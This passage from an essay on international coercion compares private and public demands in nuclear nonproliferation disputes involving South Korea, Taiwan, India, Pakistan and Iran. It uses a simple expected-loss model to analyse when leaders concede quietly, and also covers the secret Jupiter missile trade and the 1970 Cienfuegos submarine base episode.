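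O'Neill argues that building and testing nuclear weapons brings prestige more effectively than social progress does. A nuclear test has a clear result, the news spreads worldwide, and the weapon itself symbolises power. Slowly improving schools may do more for a country's people, but there is no moment when everyone agrees that the effort has succeeded. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* lists Iraq, India and Pakistan among the states that wanted nuclear weapons partly for prestige.

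If prestige depends on what people generally believe, a secret program can bring prestige only later, once people know about it. In the radar example, a (the punishment for yielding in public) would be close to zero for a leader who cancelled such a program. The clear line between success and failure also leaves some room for compromise, because a government that has never announced a test can put it off for years without anyone seeing a failure.

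O'Neill adds that a state can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by holding back. A government might say that it could build a bomb but has chosen not to. It could say the same after giving in to a private threat, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

### South Korea's reprocessing plant

President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons project in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. By late 1974 American officials had learned that his government was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) contains many of the American records of the dispute that followed.

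The State Department approached the other suppliers first. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, shared the American concerns. A French official said that France would not object to losing the sale if somebody covered the manufacturer's termination costs. Ambassador Richard Sneider then privately asked Korean ministers, in the late summer of 1975, to cancel the plant and warned them that they were putting an American loan for their next reactor at risk.

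The loan was worth $249 million, according to a State Department memorandum held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Congressional committees had already told the administration that they were unlikely to approve the money unless South Korea cancelled the plant. Sneider made his threat in private, but the Koreans didn't have to rely on his word, because Congress could block the loan even if the administration supported it.

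On 8 September the acting foreign minister still refused, telling Sneider that South Korea could not cancel and keep its credibility with France. He refused again later that autumn. Korean officials kept asking why the United States objected to their plant when Japan was buying a much larger one, and Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". The officials could feel insulted even if no newspaper reported the demand, so keeping it private removed only part of the humiliation.

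The private channel did allow some frankness. In October, American officials told the South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm called this "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to cancel if the Americans insisted. A minister who had just defended the plant in public could hardly have admitted that.

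Kissinger's advisers thought the Koreans were partly bluffing. They considered offering a moratorium so that Park could back down without losing face, but on 2 December Kissinger decided to increase the pressure first. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) describes an American threat to break off the alliance. Drawing on a CIA report, it dates the end of the French negotiations to January 1976 and the suspension of the whole weapons program to that December. *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (National Security Archive, 2017) notes that South Korean leaders denied any military aim even as they gave in.

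South Korean foreign ministry files also attribute the decision to strong American opposition, according to Yoon (2008), *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*. Park also gained something by giving in. South Korea gave Canada an assurance about the plant in January 1976, and the reactor sale went ahead the next day, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* argues that Park had delayed in order to win compensation. If so, the refusals of 1975 were partly bargaining, which makes them weaker evidence of how humiliating he found the demand.

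Secrecy was never complete. Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and in June 1975 he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would need its own nuclear capability if American protection ended. By late November the dispute over the plant had reached the press, and Japanese diplomats were asking about it. But Korean officials had always described the plant as a laboratory for study and training, which made it much less embarrassing to give up than a national bomb. Park's remark to the *Post* also gave him a reason to do without a bomb for as long as American protection lasted.

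Scholars disagree about how much prestige was at stake. Hayes and colleagues think that Park wanted nuclear weapons mostly for political and symbolic reasons. Burr cites research that stresses his fear that the United States would abandon South Korea. On either view, he had not yet staked his standing at home on a successful bomb. American officials also worried about South Korea's nuclear work in later years, but the country did not build a bomb.

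### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan gave in to American demands faster than South Korea did, but its promises were less reliable. In 1973 its foreign minister told American visitors that the government had definitely dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. By the summer of 1976 the United States had evidence that Taiwan was still trying to acquire the technology. Burr (2007) follows the exchanges through American cables in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

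The *Washington Post* reported the suspicions in late August, and the foreign minister dismissed such stories as wild. In September the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, privately demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. The government agreed within days in a confidential note, and on 17 September the cabinet publicly declared that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons or obtaining reprocessing technology. People in Taiwan heard the promise but not the demand behind it. Because their government had always denied wanting a bomb, the promise could look like a restatement of existing policy.

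By January 1977 the State Department had learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. Nobody in Taiwan outside a small circle could see whether the institute was keeping the public promise, so voters could not notice if the government broke it. That removes one reason to expect a public promise to hold better than a private one.

International inspectors then found an exit from the research reactor's fuel pond that their safeguards did not cover. In March the new Carter administration demanded much more, including suspending the reactor's operation and transferring all plutonium to the United States. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave way in April. The official reason for the shutdown was routine maintenance, and only a few people at the institute knew that this was a cover story.

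Chiang had been saying that Taiwan could make nuclear weapons but did not intend to. This boast of restraint, of the kind O'Neill describes, could have made compliance easier to bear. In March 1977 Unger questioned the claim, and Chiang agreed to stop making it. The United States had reason to object because it was trying to improve relations with Beijing, but its objection also took away a dignified explanation for giving in.

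In 1978 American inspectors found signs of a secret program to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. When Unger raised the matter, Chiang was more annoyed than Unger had ever seen him. Chiang said that few other countries would put up with such treatment, then gave a more categorical promise than before.

The 1988 dispute produced a more lasting result. That January the CIA brought Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, and his family to the United States. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell (a shielded room for handling radioactive material), which broke the earlier understandings. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and close the reactor. The Reagan administration used President Chiang's death in January to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui, into cooperating, according to ABC 17 News. The United States kept the matter out of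 multilateral forums, as The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) recounts.

The constraints on Taiwan's program were still in place in 1997, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997). Each round of private pressure had produced promises, but the earlier promises didn't stop the work. In 1988 the Americans had an informer who could report on the Taiwanese institute's work, and they shut down the equipment it needed. Inspection and dismantling probably did more to make the concession last than the choice between a private and a public demand.

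Privacy may also have mattered less to Chiang than it would to an elected leader. Burr points out that Taiwan's authoritarian leaders could ignore public opinion when making nuclear decisions. The people most likely to object were scientists and officers, and some of them knew about the American pressure. In 1977 Unger reported rumours of discontent among the nuclear leadership and advised Washington to help the moderates.

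### India's test site

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, calling it peaceful, and had not tested since. In late 1995 American satellites showed activity at its test site at Pokhran. The United States pressed Prime Minister Narasimha Rao not to test, so its demand was closer to deterrence than the demands on South Korea and Taiwan, although it also required India to halt preparations.

On 10 December the State Department prepared a private protest. The ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph to Rao's principal secretary, A. N. Varma, and warned that a test would backfire on India. Burr (2013) found that American officials avoided public statements because they thought these would be counterproductive. But on 15 December the *New York Times* published the story. The reporter had followed up a lead from a private expert, though many Indians thought the American government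 had planted the story.

India's foreign minister, who did not know about the plans, issued a denial on 19 December. That was the date originally set for the tests, according to Scroll.in. President Clinton also telephoned Rao, who assured him that India would act responsibly, and no test followed.

The order of events is uncertain. Burr places Wisner's meeting within a few days of 10 December, while Scroll.in places it a few days after the newspaper story. If Scroll.in is right, the Indian government already knew from the press what the Americans had seen, and Wisner's private warning added little.

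Rao held off testing after the leak, although it should have pushed him towards a test if publicity makes yielding harder. The Hindu nationalist opposition party, the BJP, wanted a test, and Rao now risked looking as if he had cancelled one on American orders. Schelling's point about deterrence helps explain his restraint, because India had announced nothing and Rao could deny the plan and then do nothing. The leak may even have helped the United States, because India could no longer complete a test before other governments had a chance to object.

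Rao may also never have decided to test. Ghitelman (1996), in *Intsum*, an American intelligence summary, concluded that it would be typical of Rao to let scientists prepare a test without authorising one. Ghitelman thought Rao also wanted to avoid sanctions and protect his economic reforms. A writer in ThePrint even argues that there were only cursory plans. The American diplomat Strobe Talbott, who had pressed Rao in private on a visit to Washington, thought he was "genuinely torn". If Rao was undecided, the threat of sanctions could have mattered a good deal, but we cannot clearly credit either the private warning or the leak.

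The restraint lasted about two and a half years. The BJP leader Atal Bihari Vajpayee authorised test preparations during a brief term in 1996 and carried out several tests in May 1998, soon after returning to power. Pakistan tested later that month.

The 1998 tests took the United States by surprise. Burr attributes this partly to a deception campaign and much better concealment at Pokhran, both of which drew on the experience of 1995. A coercer that makes a private demand without evidence can expect a denial, as when Varma told Wisner he had no idea what Wisner was talking about. But presenting evidence shows the target what it needs to hide next time, a drawback of private demands that the radar example leaves out. The Indians had seen Wisner's photographs even though he refused to leave them behind.

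It is hard to say how much the photographs contributed. The newspaper story also revealed that satellites were watching the site, and Indian officials had learned from earlier episodes too. American analysts failed to examine the relevant images in time, and experts at the Livermore weapons laboratory had a low opinion of what India could do.

The clear line around testing also gave India a reason to delay testing that it could state with pride. In October 1996 Raja Ramanna, a leading figure in the nuclear program, said India already had a capability that did not need testing. An American arms control official thought such remarks did a lot to restrain India. The United States had discouraged a similar boast in Taiwan.

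### Pakistan and the American Congress

In Pakistan's case, privacy protected the American administration from Congress. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for aid to the Afghan resistance. American law restricted aid to countries developing nuclear weapons, so proof of Pakistan's weapons program could have forced the administration to choose between supporting the resistance and upholding its nonproliferation policy.

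In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, with evidence that Pakistani agents were trying to buy weapon components abroad. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts that Zia said the information must be true and then denied everything. In a US Embassy Pakistan cable, *My Final Meeting with President Zia*, Walters reported that Zia also hoped Pakistan could defend itself before the administration informed Congress. A summary of the cable adds that Zia refused to put the admission in writing, probably to save face. In a letter to Reagan, he called the intelligence a total fabrication. So a leader may try to protect his dignity even in a confidential letter.

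More private promises followed. In October Zia gave his word of honour, as recorded in the State Department's *Pakistan Nuclear Issue* (1982), but the next month Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was overwhelming evidence that Zia was breaking his assurances. When Zia visited Washington in December, Reagan set out limits that the National Security Archive lists:

- Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device;
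- it must not transfer the technology for one;
- it must not violate international safeguards;
- it must not reprocess fuel outside those safeguards.

By 1984 Zia had also promised not to enrich uranium above 5%, far below the level a weapon needs. The Express Tribune (2015) reports from declassified documents that Pakistan broke this promise too. In 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, warned that if nothing happened, Zia would conclude that he could "lie to us with impunity".

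Adelman's warning describes a private threat that has lost its credibility. Zia could see that the United States needed him, and each time he broke a promise and went unpunished, he had more reason to expect the aid to continue. In terms of the radar example, w (the loss he would suffer if the threat was real) may have been large, but p (his belief that it was real) was low.

Publicity could have raised p because Congress was less willing than the administration to overlook the program. From 1985 a law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Officials feared that he could not do so if the Pakistanis told them the truth. Zia promised not to embarrass the president, but by 1987 American diplomats worried that Zia was about to break that promise too.

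Criminal cases threatened to expose the arrangement. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, who was trying to smuggle out krytrons, switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. He was deported after a plea bargain, according to History News Network's *Declassified State Department Documents Disclose Internal U.S. Government Debate*. The Wilson Center thinks officials may have interfered to limit bad publicity. In 1987 agents caught another man buying supplies for Pakistan's enrichment plant, and even after his conviction Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

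Privacy let both governments avoid enforcement. Zia kept the program and the aid, and Reagan kept the supply route to Afghanistan. This is strong evidence that a private demand can substitute for coercion when the coercer has other business with the target. Myrick and Weinstein saw something similar when embassies kept political prisoners off the agenda.

A public ultimatum might not have worked either. The United States cut off aid in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and Pakistan kept its nuclear program, though an earlier cut-off might have had more effect. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1981 that Pakistan would not give up the program. According to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation, Pakistani politicians and scientists had come to equate the bomb with national survival after India defeated Pakistan in 1971, and leading scientists had tied their careers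 to it. A public ultimatum could have helped them rally public support for the program.

Pakistan did refrain from testing until 1998, although it is unclear how much American pressure contributed. A test would have been impossible to hide and would have ended the pretence on which the aid depended. Zia could postpone a test while continuing to prepare for one.

### Iran's enrichment program

Iran's case differs from the others because its people knew about both the program and the threats. In March 2025 President Trump told a television interviewer that he had written to Iran's supreme leader to propose negotiations, and that the alternative was military action. American and Iranian negotiators then met in private, but the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said on television that the United States could not allow Iran even 1% of an enrichment capability. In June, Israel and then the United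 States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Iranian officials had long argued that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty entitles Iran to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. After the bombing, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Fox News that Iran could not give up enrichment because it was an achievement of its own scientists and was now a matter of national pride. The attacks seem to have made the program a more important national symbol, at least in the government's account.

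The United States began a larger military campaign against Iran in 2026. On 8 June, three months into it, Trump said publicly that the United States held "all the cards" because it had defeated Iran militarily. In *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, Brewer (2026) argues that the United States was still struggling to turn military superiority into the political results it wanted.

The United States and Iran negotiated a memorandum of understanding in private, but its terms came out almost at once. A leaked text showed that Iran's enriched uranium would stay in the country for dilution (The Jerusalem Post, *Regime's uranium to be diluted in Iran, with IAEA supervision, MoU establishes*). On 17 June, American officials dictated all 14 points to reporters on condition of anonymity (CBS News, *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S*, 2026). Iran's official news agency released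 the full text the next day (China Daily, *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU*, 2026). The governments planned to sign the memorandum in Switzerland on 19 June (Raufoglu, *US Officials Disclose Details Of Framework Deal With Iran*).

The wording gave Iran's leaders ways to defend the agreement at home. In the version printed in Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), Iran "reaffirms" that it will not acquire nuclear weapons, which makes the promise sound like an existing policy. Iran also agrees to a process for dealing with its enriched uranium, with dilution inside the country under international supervision as the minimum. On enrichment itself, the two sides agree only to talks. Until they reach a final deal, Iran keeps its nuclear program as it is, and the United States imposes no new sanctions and sends no more forces to the region.

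Iran could also point to what it would receive. The United States promised to lift its naval blockade, allow oil exports, release frozen funds and work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Both countries promised not to threaten or attack each other. American officials could point to the dilution of the uranium and the promise not to build a weapon. Iran's government published the text itself, which suggests that it did not expect the terms to look like surrender, although it had little left to hide after the American briefing.

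The memorandum allowed 60 days, extendable by agreement, for settling the harder questions, so it isn't evidence that Iran gave up enrichment or that any concession lasted. But even after a public demand for zero enrichment, backed by two rounds of war, the text contained no promise to stop enriching. Private pressure might have done no better, since Iran's leaders had military as well as symbolic reasons to keep the program. The war gave them another reason to want a deterrent.

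### Did dependence on the United States decide the outcome?

South Korea and Taiwan made the largest concessions, and both relied on the United States for protection. Political scientist Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) combines statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with case studies of these two programs. Miller argues that states that depend more on the United States for trade and security have more to lose from American sanctions. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made such sanctions much more predictable, dependent states have mostly avoided starting weapons programs. The states that started them anyway had less to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

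The radar example shows why dependence could make privacy unimportant. Suppose giving up a program is a loss of 4 for the target, yielding in public adds 7 to that loss, and losing American protection would be a loss of 50. The target will then concede in private if it puts the chance that the threat is real above 8%, and in public if it puts that chance above 22%. A target that takes the threat at all seriously would concede either way. South Korea and Taiwan might therefore have given in to public ultimatums too.

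Dependence can't be the whole explanation, because Pakistan also relied on American money and weapons. The United States was unwilling to withdraw them because it depended on Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, and Zia knew it. India and Iran fit Miller's account better. India depended less on the United States and held back only for a time, while Iran had no American protection or aid to lose.

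A threat to withdraw protection can also strengthen the motive for a weapons program. Park wanted a bomb partly because he doubted that the Americans would defend South Korea. White House staff warned in 1975 that cancelling the French plant would leave this motive in place. The threat to end the alliance worked because Park needed American protection more than he needed a bomb that might be years away. It could have backfired if he had concluded that the Americans were leaving anyway.

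The allies' dependence on the United States may also explain why these demands were private. The United States had good reason to avoid a public quarrel with an ally it was pledged to defend, and the ally had good reason to comply whether the demand was public or private. Because of this selection effect, the South Korean and Taiwanese cases are weak evidence that privacy caused the concessions.

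The laws that Miller emphasises suggest a way to combine the advantages of public and private demands. A law that penalises any country for importing certain technology makes the threat public without naming a target. Diplomats can then tell one government privately that the law is about to apply to it. Something similar happened in South Korea, where Congress's position made the threat believable. Pakistan shows the weakness of this approach, since a president who doesn't want to apply the law can ignore violations.

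### The five cases together

| | Demand and channel | What the target's public knew | What the target conceded | Did it last? | Main rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Cancel the French plant; private | Some hints of a weapons aim; officials called the plant a laboratory | Cancelled the plant and suspended the program | Largely, despite later American worries | Dependence; suppliers acting together |
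| Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1988 | End reprocessing and suspend, later close, the reactor; private | A public promise, but not the demand behind it | Repeated promises, then closure | Only after 1988 | Dependence; inspections |
| India, 1995 | Do not test; private, then leaked | Press reports and an official denial | No test | Until May 1998 | Rao may never have decided to test |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Stay within limits on weapons work; private | Official denials | No test, but weapons work continued | Tested in May 1998 | The Afghan war made the threat weak |
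| Iran, 2025–26 | End enrichment; public, with private talks | The demand, the war and the final text | Dilution of its uranium; talks on enrichment | Main terms left to a later deal | War and large inducements |

None of these governments gave up a program that it had already promoted to its people as a source of national pride. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned work that was largely hidden. India, Pakistan and Iran had staked more of their national standing on their programs, and they made concessions that did not require publicly giving them up. India and Pakistan put off a test, and Iran agreed to dilute uranium without renouncing enrichment.

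In these cases, the evidence for private pressure is strongest when it is used to stop a program before it becomes a source of national pride, provided that the coercer can inspect the result and is willing to carry out its threat. Once a program is famous, a private demand to delay or limit it seems more likely to succeed than a demand to abandon it. It is hard to judge from these cases whether a public ultimatum would have done worse, because the only target that openly faced one was also at war with the coercer.

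## Keeping a concession secret and making it last

A leader who gives in privately avoids punishment at home only while the public doesn't know why the government acted. The coercer worries about whether the target will keep the bargain once the threat has passed. Hiding a concession can make it harder to check and easier to undo.

### Ways to give in quietly

Suppose the prime minister in the radar example has decided to close the station but doesn't want to seem to be obeying the large state. The obvious method is a cover story, preferably one that is partly true. When the United States removed its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in 1963, to keep its secret promise to the Soviet Union, American officials called the step "modernization". The Jupiters were in fact obsolete and vulnerable, and submarines carrying Polaris missiles replaced them. According to the National Security Archive,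 the United States also removed its Jupiters from Italy, which the two sides had not discussed, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. The prime minister could likewise close three old radar stations when the large state cares about only one, though that is a larger concession.

The prime minister could also wait. Robert Kennedy promised that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in four or five months, by which time fewer people might connect their removal with Cuba. But a fixed date can arouse suspicion. Henry Kissinger, who had no inside knowledge of the deal, found that "almost everyone" he talked to in Rome believed there was one. Some of them pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting to remove the missiles, according to a mailing preserved by the Archive of Political Emails.

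The government could also wind the station down gradually, cutting its hours, then its staff, then its budget. Or it could let a maintenance contract expire without announcing it. Because it would then be complying by doing nothing, it would get some of the cover that Schelling saw in giving in to deterrence.

Slow methods are less attractive to the coercer because, for the first few months, a target that is winding down a program looks much like one that is stalling. The coercer might therefore accept a slow closure only if the target takes an early step that satellites or inspectors can see.

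### Who has to keep quiet

The coercer's leaders have to keep the secret too, and they may be tempted to present the concession as a victory. In October 1970, after private American pressure, a Soviet ship that serviced submarines left the Cuban port of Cienfuegos. Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told a small group of officials that there should be "no stance that we forced them to back down". But Nixon was willing to keep the secret only while doing so did him no harm. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 13 October records that he also wanted to avoid stories that there had been nothing at Cienfuegos, and that he would leak the whole sequence of events if stories leaked out again.

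A coercer may have its own reasons for staying quiet. Soviet pilots secretly fought Western air forces in the Korean War. Austin Carson examines this secrecy in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and argues that major powers hide foreign involvement in a conflict when they fear the conflict could escalate. They often know what the other side is doing but don't publicise it, because publicity would put them under pressure to escalate that would be hard to resist. Carson calls this "tacit collusion", and rivals can do it without trusting each other or agreeing to anything.

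If the same reasoning applies to coercion, a coercer that fears a wider conflict should be more willing to keep a target's concession secret. But the two sides in Korea were hiding a fight that neither had won. A coercer that has won a concession can boast about it, so it is probably less likely to stay silent, especially before an election.

Restricting a secret to a few officials makes a leak less likely, but senior officials who are left out may deal with the target without knowing about the other talks. In October 1970 Secretary of State William Rogers complained that Kissinger had been meeting Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, about Cuba without telling him. Rogers had spoken to Dobrynin himself and "looked foolish", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. A target that hears different things from two senior officials may not know which of them speaks for the government.

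### What the risk of a leak does to the calculation

Let L be the probability, in the target's view, that the truth will come out while it can still hurt the leader. In the radar example, conceding in private then costs the target c + L × a on average, where c is the loss of the radar and a is the punishment for yielding in view. The target will concede when its belief in the threat, p, satisfies

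p > (c + L × a) / w

where w is the loss from an embargo. With w = 10, c = 4, a = 7 and a belief of 0.5, resisting carries an expected loss of 5 and conceding a loss of 4 + 7L. The private demand works only if L is below about 0.14, or one chance in seven. People may also punish a leader more harshly for hiding a surrender than for surrendering openly. If that raises a to 10, L has to be below 0.10.

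The table gives the highest leak probability at which the target would still concede.

| Punishment if the truth comes out | Target half believes the threat (p = 0.5) | Target mostly believes it (p = 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| a = 7 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| a = 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A target that takes the threat seriously can therefore accept a much higher risk of exposure than one that partly believes it, which will concede only if the concession is very likely to stay secret.

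Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. L then stays within the 0.14 limit if at most fifteen people know, and within the 0.10 limit if at most ten do. Nine American officials knew about the Jupiter deal. Closing a large facility would normally involve many more people, though most of them could do their jobs without knowing the real reason. Leaks are also rarely independent, since several members of a faction that opposes the concession may be willing to talk.

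The formula leaves out what happens if the demand leaks after the leader has refused it. If public defiance is worth 4 to the leader, as in the earlier example, including this possibility lowers the limit on L from 0.14 to 0.09. A leader who expects a leak has two reasons to refuse, because the leak would expose a concession but would bring public credit for defiance.

### The missiles in Turkey

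On 27 October 1962 Khrushchev publicly offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. In his written reply, President Kennedy took up an earlier, private offer in which Khrushchev had asked only for a pledge not to invade Cuba. That evening Robert Kennedy secretly promised Dobrynin that the Turkish missiles would go as well. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal the next day. To anyone who didn't know about the promise, he seemed to have asked for the removal of the Turkish missiles and settled for the pledge alone.

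The secrecy therefore made the target look weaker than it was. It protected Kennedy, who would have faced criticism at home and in the NATO alliance for bargaining away an ally's missiles. When Khrushchev confirmed the trade in a private letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back to Dobrynin, saying such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his political career. The president told all three living former presidents there had been no such deal. He also secretly edited a magazine article that attacked his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, for wanting one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022).

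The case shows that a coercer may need privacy as much as its target does. Kennedy could offer more in secret than in public, which may have made a settlement easier, although Jervis and Pauly doubt that the extra offer was necessary. The Soviet concession was not a quiet one, because the removal of the missiles from Cuba was public knowledge.

The removal of American missiles from Turkey shows how much effort a cover story can take. Turkey's generals were reluctant to lose missiles they saw as a symbol of American protection, so the United States reversed planned cuts in military aid and sent a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir. The State Department told its embassies not to help journalists photograph the dismantling, but advised against stopping anyone from photographing the trucks, since too much mystery would attract attention. John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal,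 did not know the real reason for it, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told him not to ask.

The last Jupiter missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about six months after the promise. The secret came out in stages. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, contained strong hints of the deal, but its editor, Theodore Sorensen, had cut the explicit passages. In 1970 the former Turkish leader İsmet İnönü told parliament that his government had learned of a deal. President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, confirmed the deal in 1988, and Sorensen admitted the cuts in 1989.

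Many people had suspected the truth long before that, but their suspicions apparently did Kennedy little damage. Suspicion may harm a leader far less than proof does. By the time the proof appeared, both Kennedys had been dead for two decades. For a leader who expects to leave office in a few years, L can be small even if historians are certain to find out eventually.

### The submarine base at Cienfuegos

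In September 1970 American officials concluded that the Soviet navy was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast. Aerial photographs showed barges, new barracks and a submarine tender (a ship that supplies and repairs submarines). They also showed soccer fields but no baseball fields, which suggested that the residents would be Soviet rather than Cuban.

Kissinger (1970), in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, described Nixon's choices in terms close to Kurizaki's. A direct private approach would let the Soviets leave without losing face, while a public ultimatum would give them "no graceful way out". But if the Soviets were testing American resolve, they might not believe anything less than an ultimatum.

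Nixon told his advisers on 23 September that he wanted a tough line in private and a calm one in public. He thought public belligerence would force the Soviets to respond in the same way, which is the kind of pressure Carson describes. He also wanted to avoid an uproar before the congressional elections in November, so privacy would again protect the coercer. In the same meeting, he asked whether the United States could blockade Cuba or mine the harbour.

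Two days later the Pentagon released the details of the Soviet activity by mistake. Kissinger met Dobrynin that afternoon and found his face "ashen". He told Dobrynin that the United States knew there was a base, and that the White House had publicly implied it wasn't sure so that the Soviets could withdraw without a confrontation. He said that if the ships left, especially the tender, the United States would regard the matter as a training exercise. Otherwise it was prepared to take other measures, including public ones.

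On 6 October the Soviet government replied privately that it had done nothing in Cuba to violate the understanding that ended the 1962 crisis, and would not do so. Three days later Kissinger gave Dobrynin a list of what the United States would consider a base. The tender left Cienfuegos on 10 October. On 13 October the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed reports of a base as fabrications. American officials helped the Soviet government deny that it had given way. The Pentagon said publicly that the Soviets were probably not building a base, and the State Department called the TASS statement positive.

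The Soviet Union complied only in part, as the later movements of its ships show:

- The tender went no further than Mariel, another Cuban port, and was back in Cienfuegos on 7 November.
- In late November the guns around the harbour were gone, but the barges, mooring buoys and submarine net were still there.
- The tender left the Caribbean on 3 January 1971, 82 days after the TASS statement. The Soviets had a tender back in the area 41 days later.
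- In April 1972 a Soviet submarine armed with ballistic missiles visited the Bay of Nipe, elsewhere in Cuba, where a tender was waiting.

The November details come from Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* to Nixon. Haig (1971) counted the days in *Soviet Submarine Tenders in Cuban Waters*, and the National Security Council (1972) recorded the submarine's visit.

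The 1972 visit did not clearly break the agreement. American planners had listed visits by ballistic missile submarines as unacceptable, but the note Kissinger handed over did not mention visits. A State Department record of 23 October 1970 shows that Dobrynin had also insisted that Soviet ships could make occasional port calls. *Confrontation Confidential* (2023), a study of the crisis, concludes that the United States compelled the Soviet Union to abandon the base, and that further talks ending in May 1971 restricted the tenders. The Soviets seem to have given up the base while continuing to test what else they could do.

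It's less clear that privacy produced this result. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, had predicted the Soviets would withdraw "if permitted to do so quietly", and they did. But Dobrynin heard the private demand only after the Pentagon had made the activity public. The publicity may have helped convince the Soviets that Nixon could not ignore the base. Hyland also thought they had planned the operation so that they could retreat if the Americans objected. If so, a firm request might have been enough, public or private. The episode is fairly good evidence that a coercer can express concern publicly and make threats privately while still leaving its target room to deny everything.

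### When the coercer asks for more

In May 1971 Dobrynin told Kissinger that the understanding had outraged the Soviet military. Officers thought that once the Soviet Union accepted any limits, the Americans would "keep pressing and pressing" until it had no military operations left in the Caribbean, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dobrynin had reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to stop Kissinger from complaining about another tender. But the fear makes sense, because the coercer knows about a concession even when it is kept private.

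Todd Sechser argues that weak states sometimes resist strong ones to build a reputation for toughness and so deter later demands. Sechser later found that targets were more likely to resist coercers that were nearby, had attacked them before or could easily send forces abroad. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, accept the finding but explain it differently. They think a target that expects more demands whether or not it gives in has nothing to gain by giving in, even if it doesn't care about looking tough.

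Strong coercers also tend to ask for more from the start. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how Stalin demanded a naval base, a new border and several islands from Finland in 1939. Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked which islands the Finns might give up. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate.

Some governments won't even discuss a settlement for fear of looking weak to the enemy. The United States made more than 2,000 attempts to open talks with North Vietnam in the first three years of the war. North Vietnam agreed only in 1968, after the Tet Offensive had shown that it could withstand American escalation. APARC's *Decoding Diplomacy* describes a model of this problem by Oriana Skylar Mastro and David Siegel, in which an enemy can do little to help a government save face because the enemy itself will see the willingness to talk as weakness.

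This is a serious objection to the idea that privacy makes yielding painless, but it applies to public concessions too. If the fear of further demands adds 2 to the target's loss from conceding privately, it adds at least 2 to the loss from conceding publicly. The fear therefore makes compellence harder without giving public ultimatums an advantage. A public concession also shows every other government that the target gives in under pressure, so more governments might try to coerce it later.

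Private talks can still go badly wrong if the coercer keeps asking for more. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly describes the negotiations between the United States and Japan before Pearl Harbor. When Japan offered significant concessions in August 1941, President Roosevelt added two conditions. When Japan was ready to compromise again in November, the United States made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that no concession would end the American oil embargo.

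### A promise that nobody else heard

A target needs to believe that the coercer will hold back if it complies. Pauly illustrates this with the WannaCry computer attack of 2017. Hackers locked the files on 230,000 machines and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim, but gave them little reason to think that paying would get their files back. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid.

Strength makes such promises harder to believe. In a survey experiment, Cebul and colleagues asked Americans about an imaginary confrontation in which China made demands of the United States. When China was more powerful in the scenario, respondents found its threats more credible but its promises of restraint less credible. They believed the promises more if China had shown restraint after earlier concessions. Secret restraint can't build this reputation with other countries, although the target will remember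 it.

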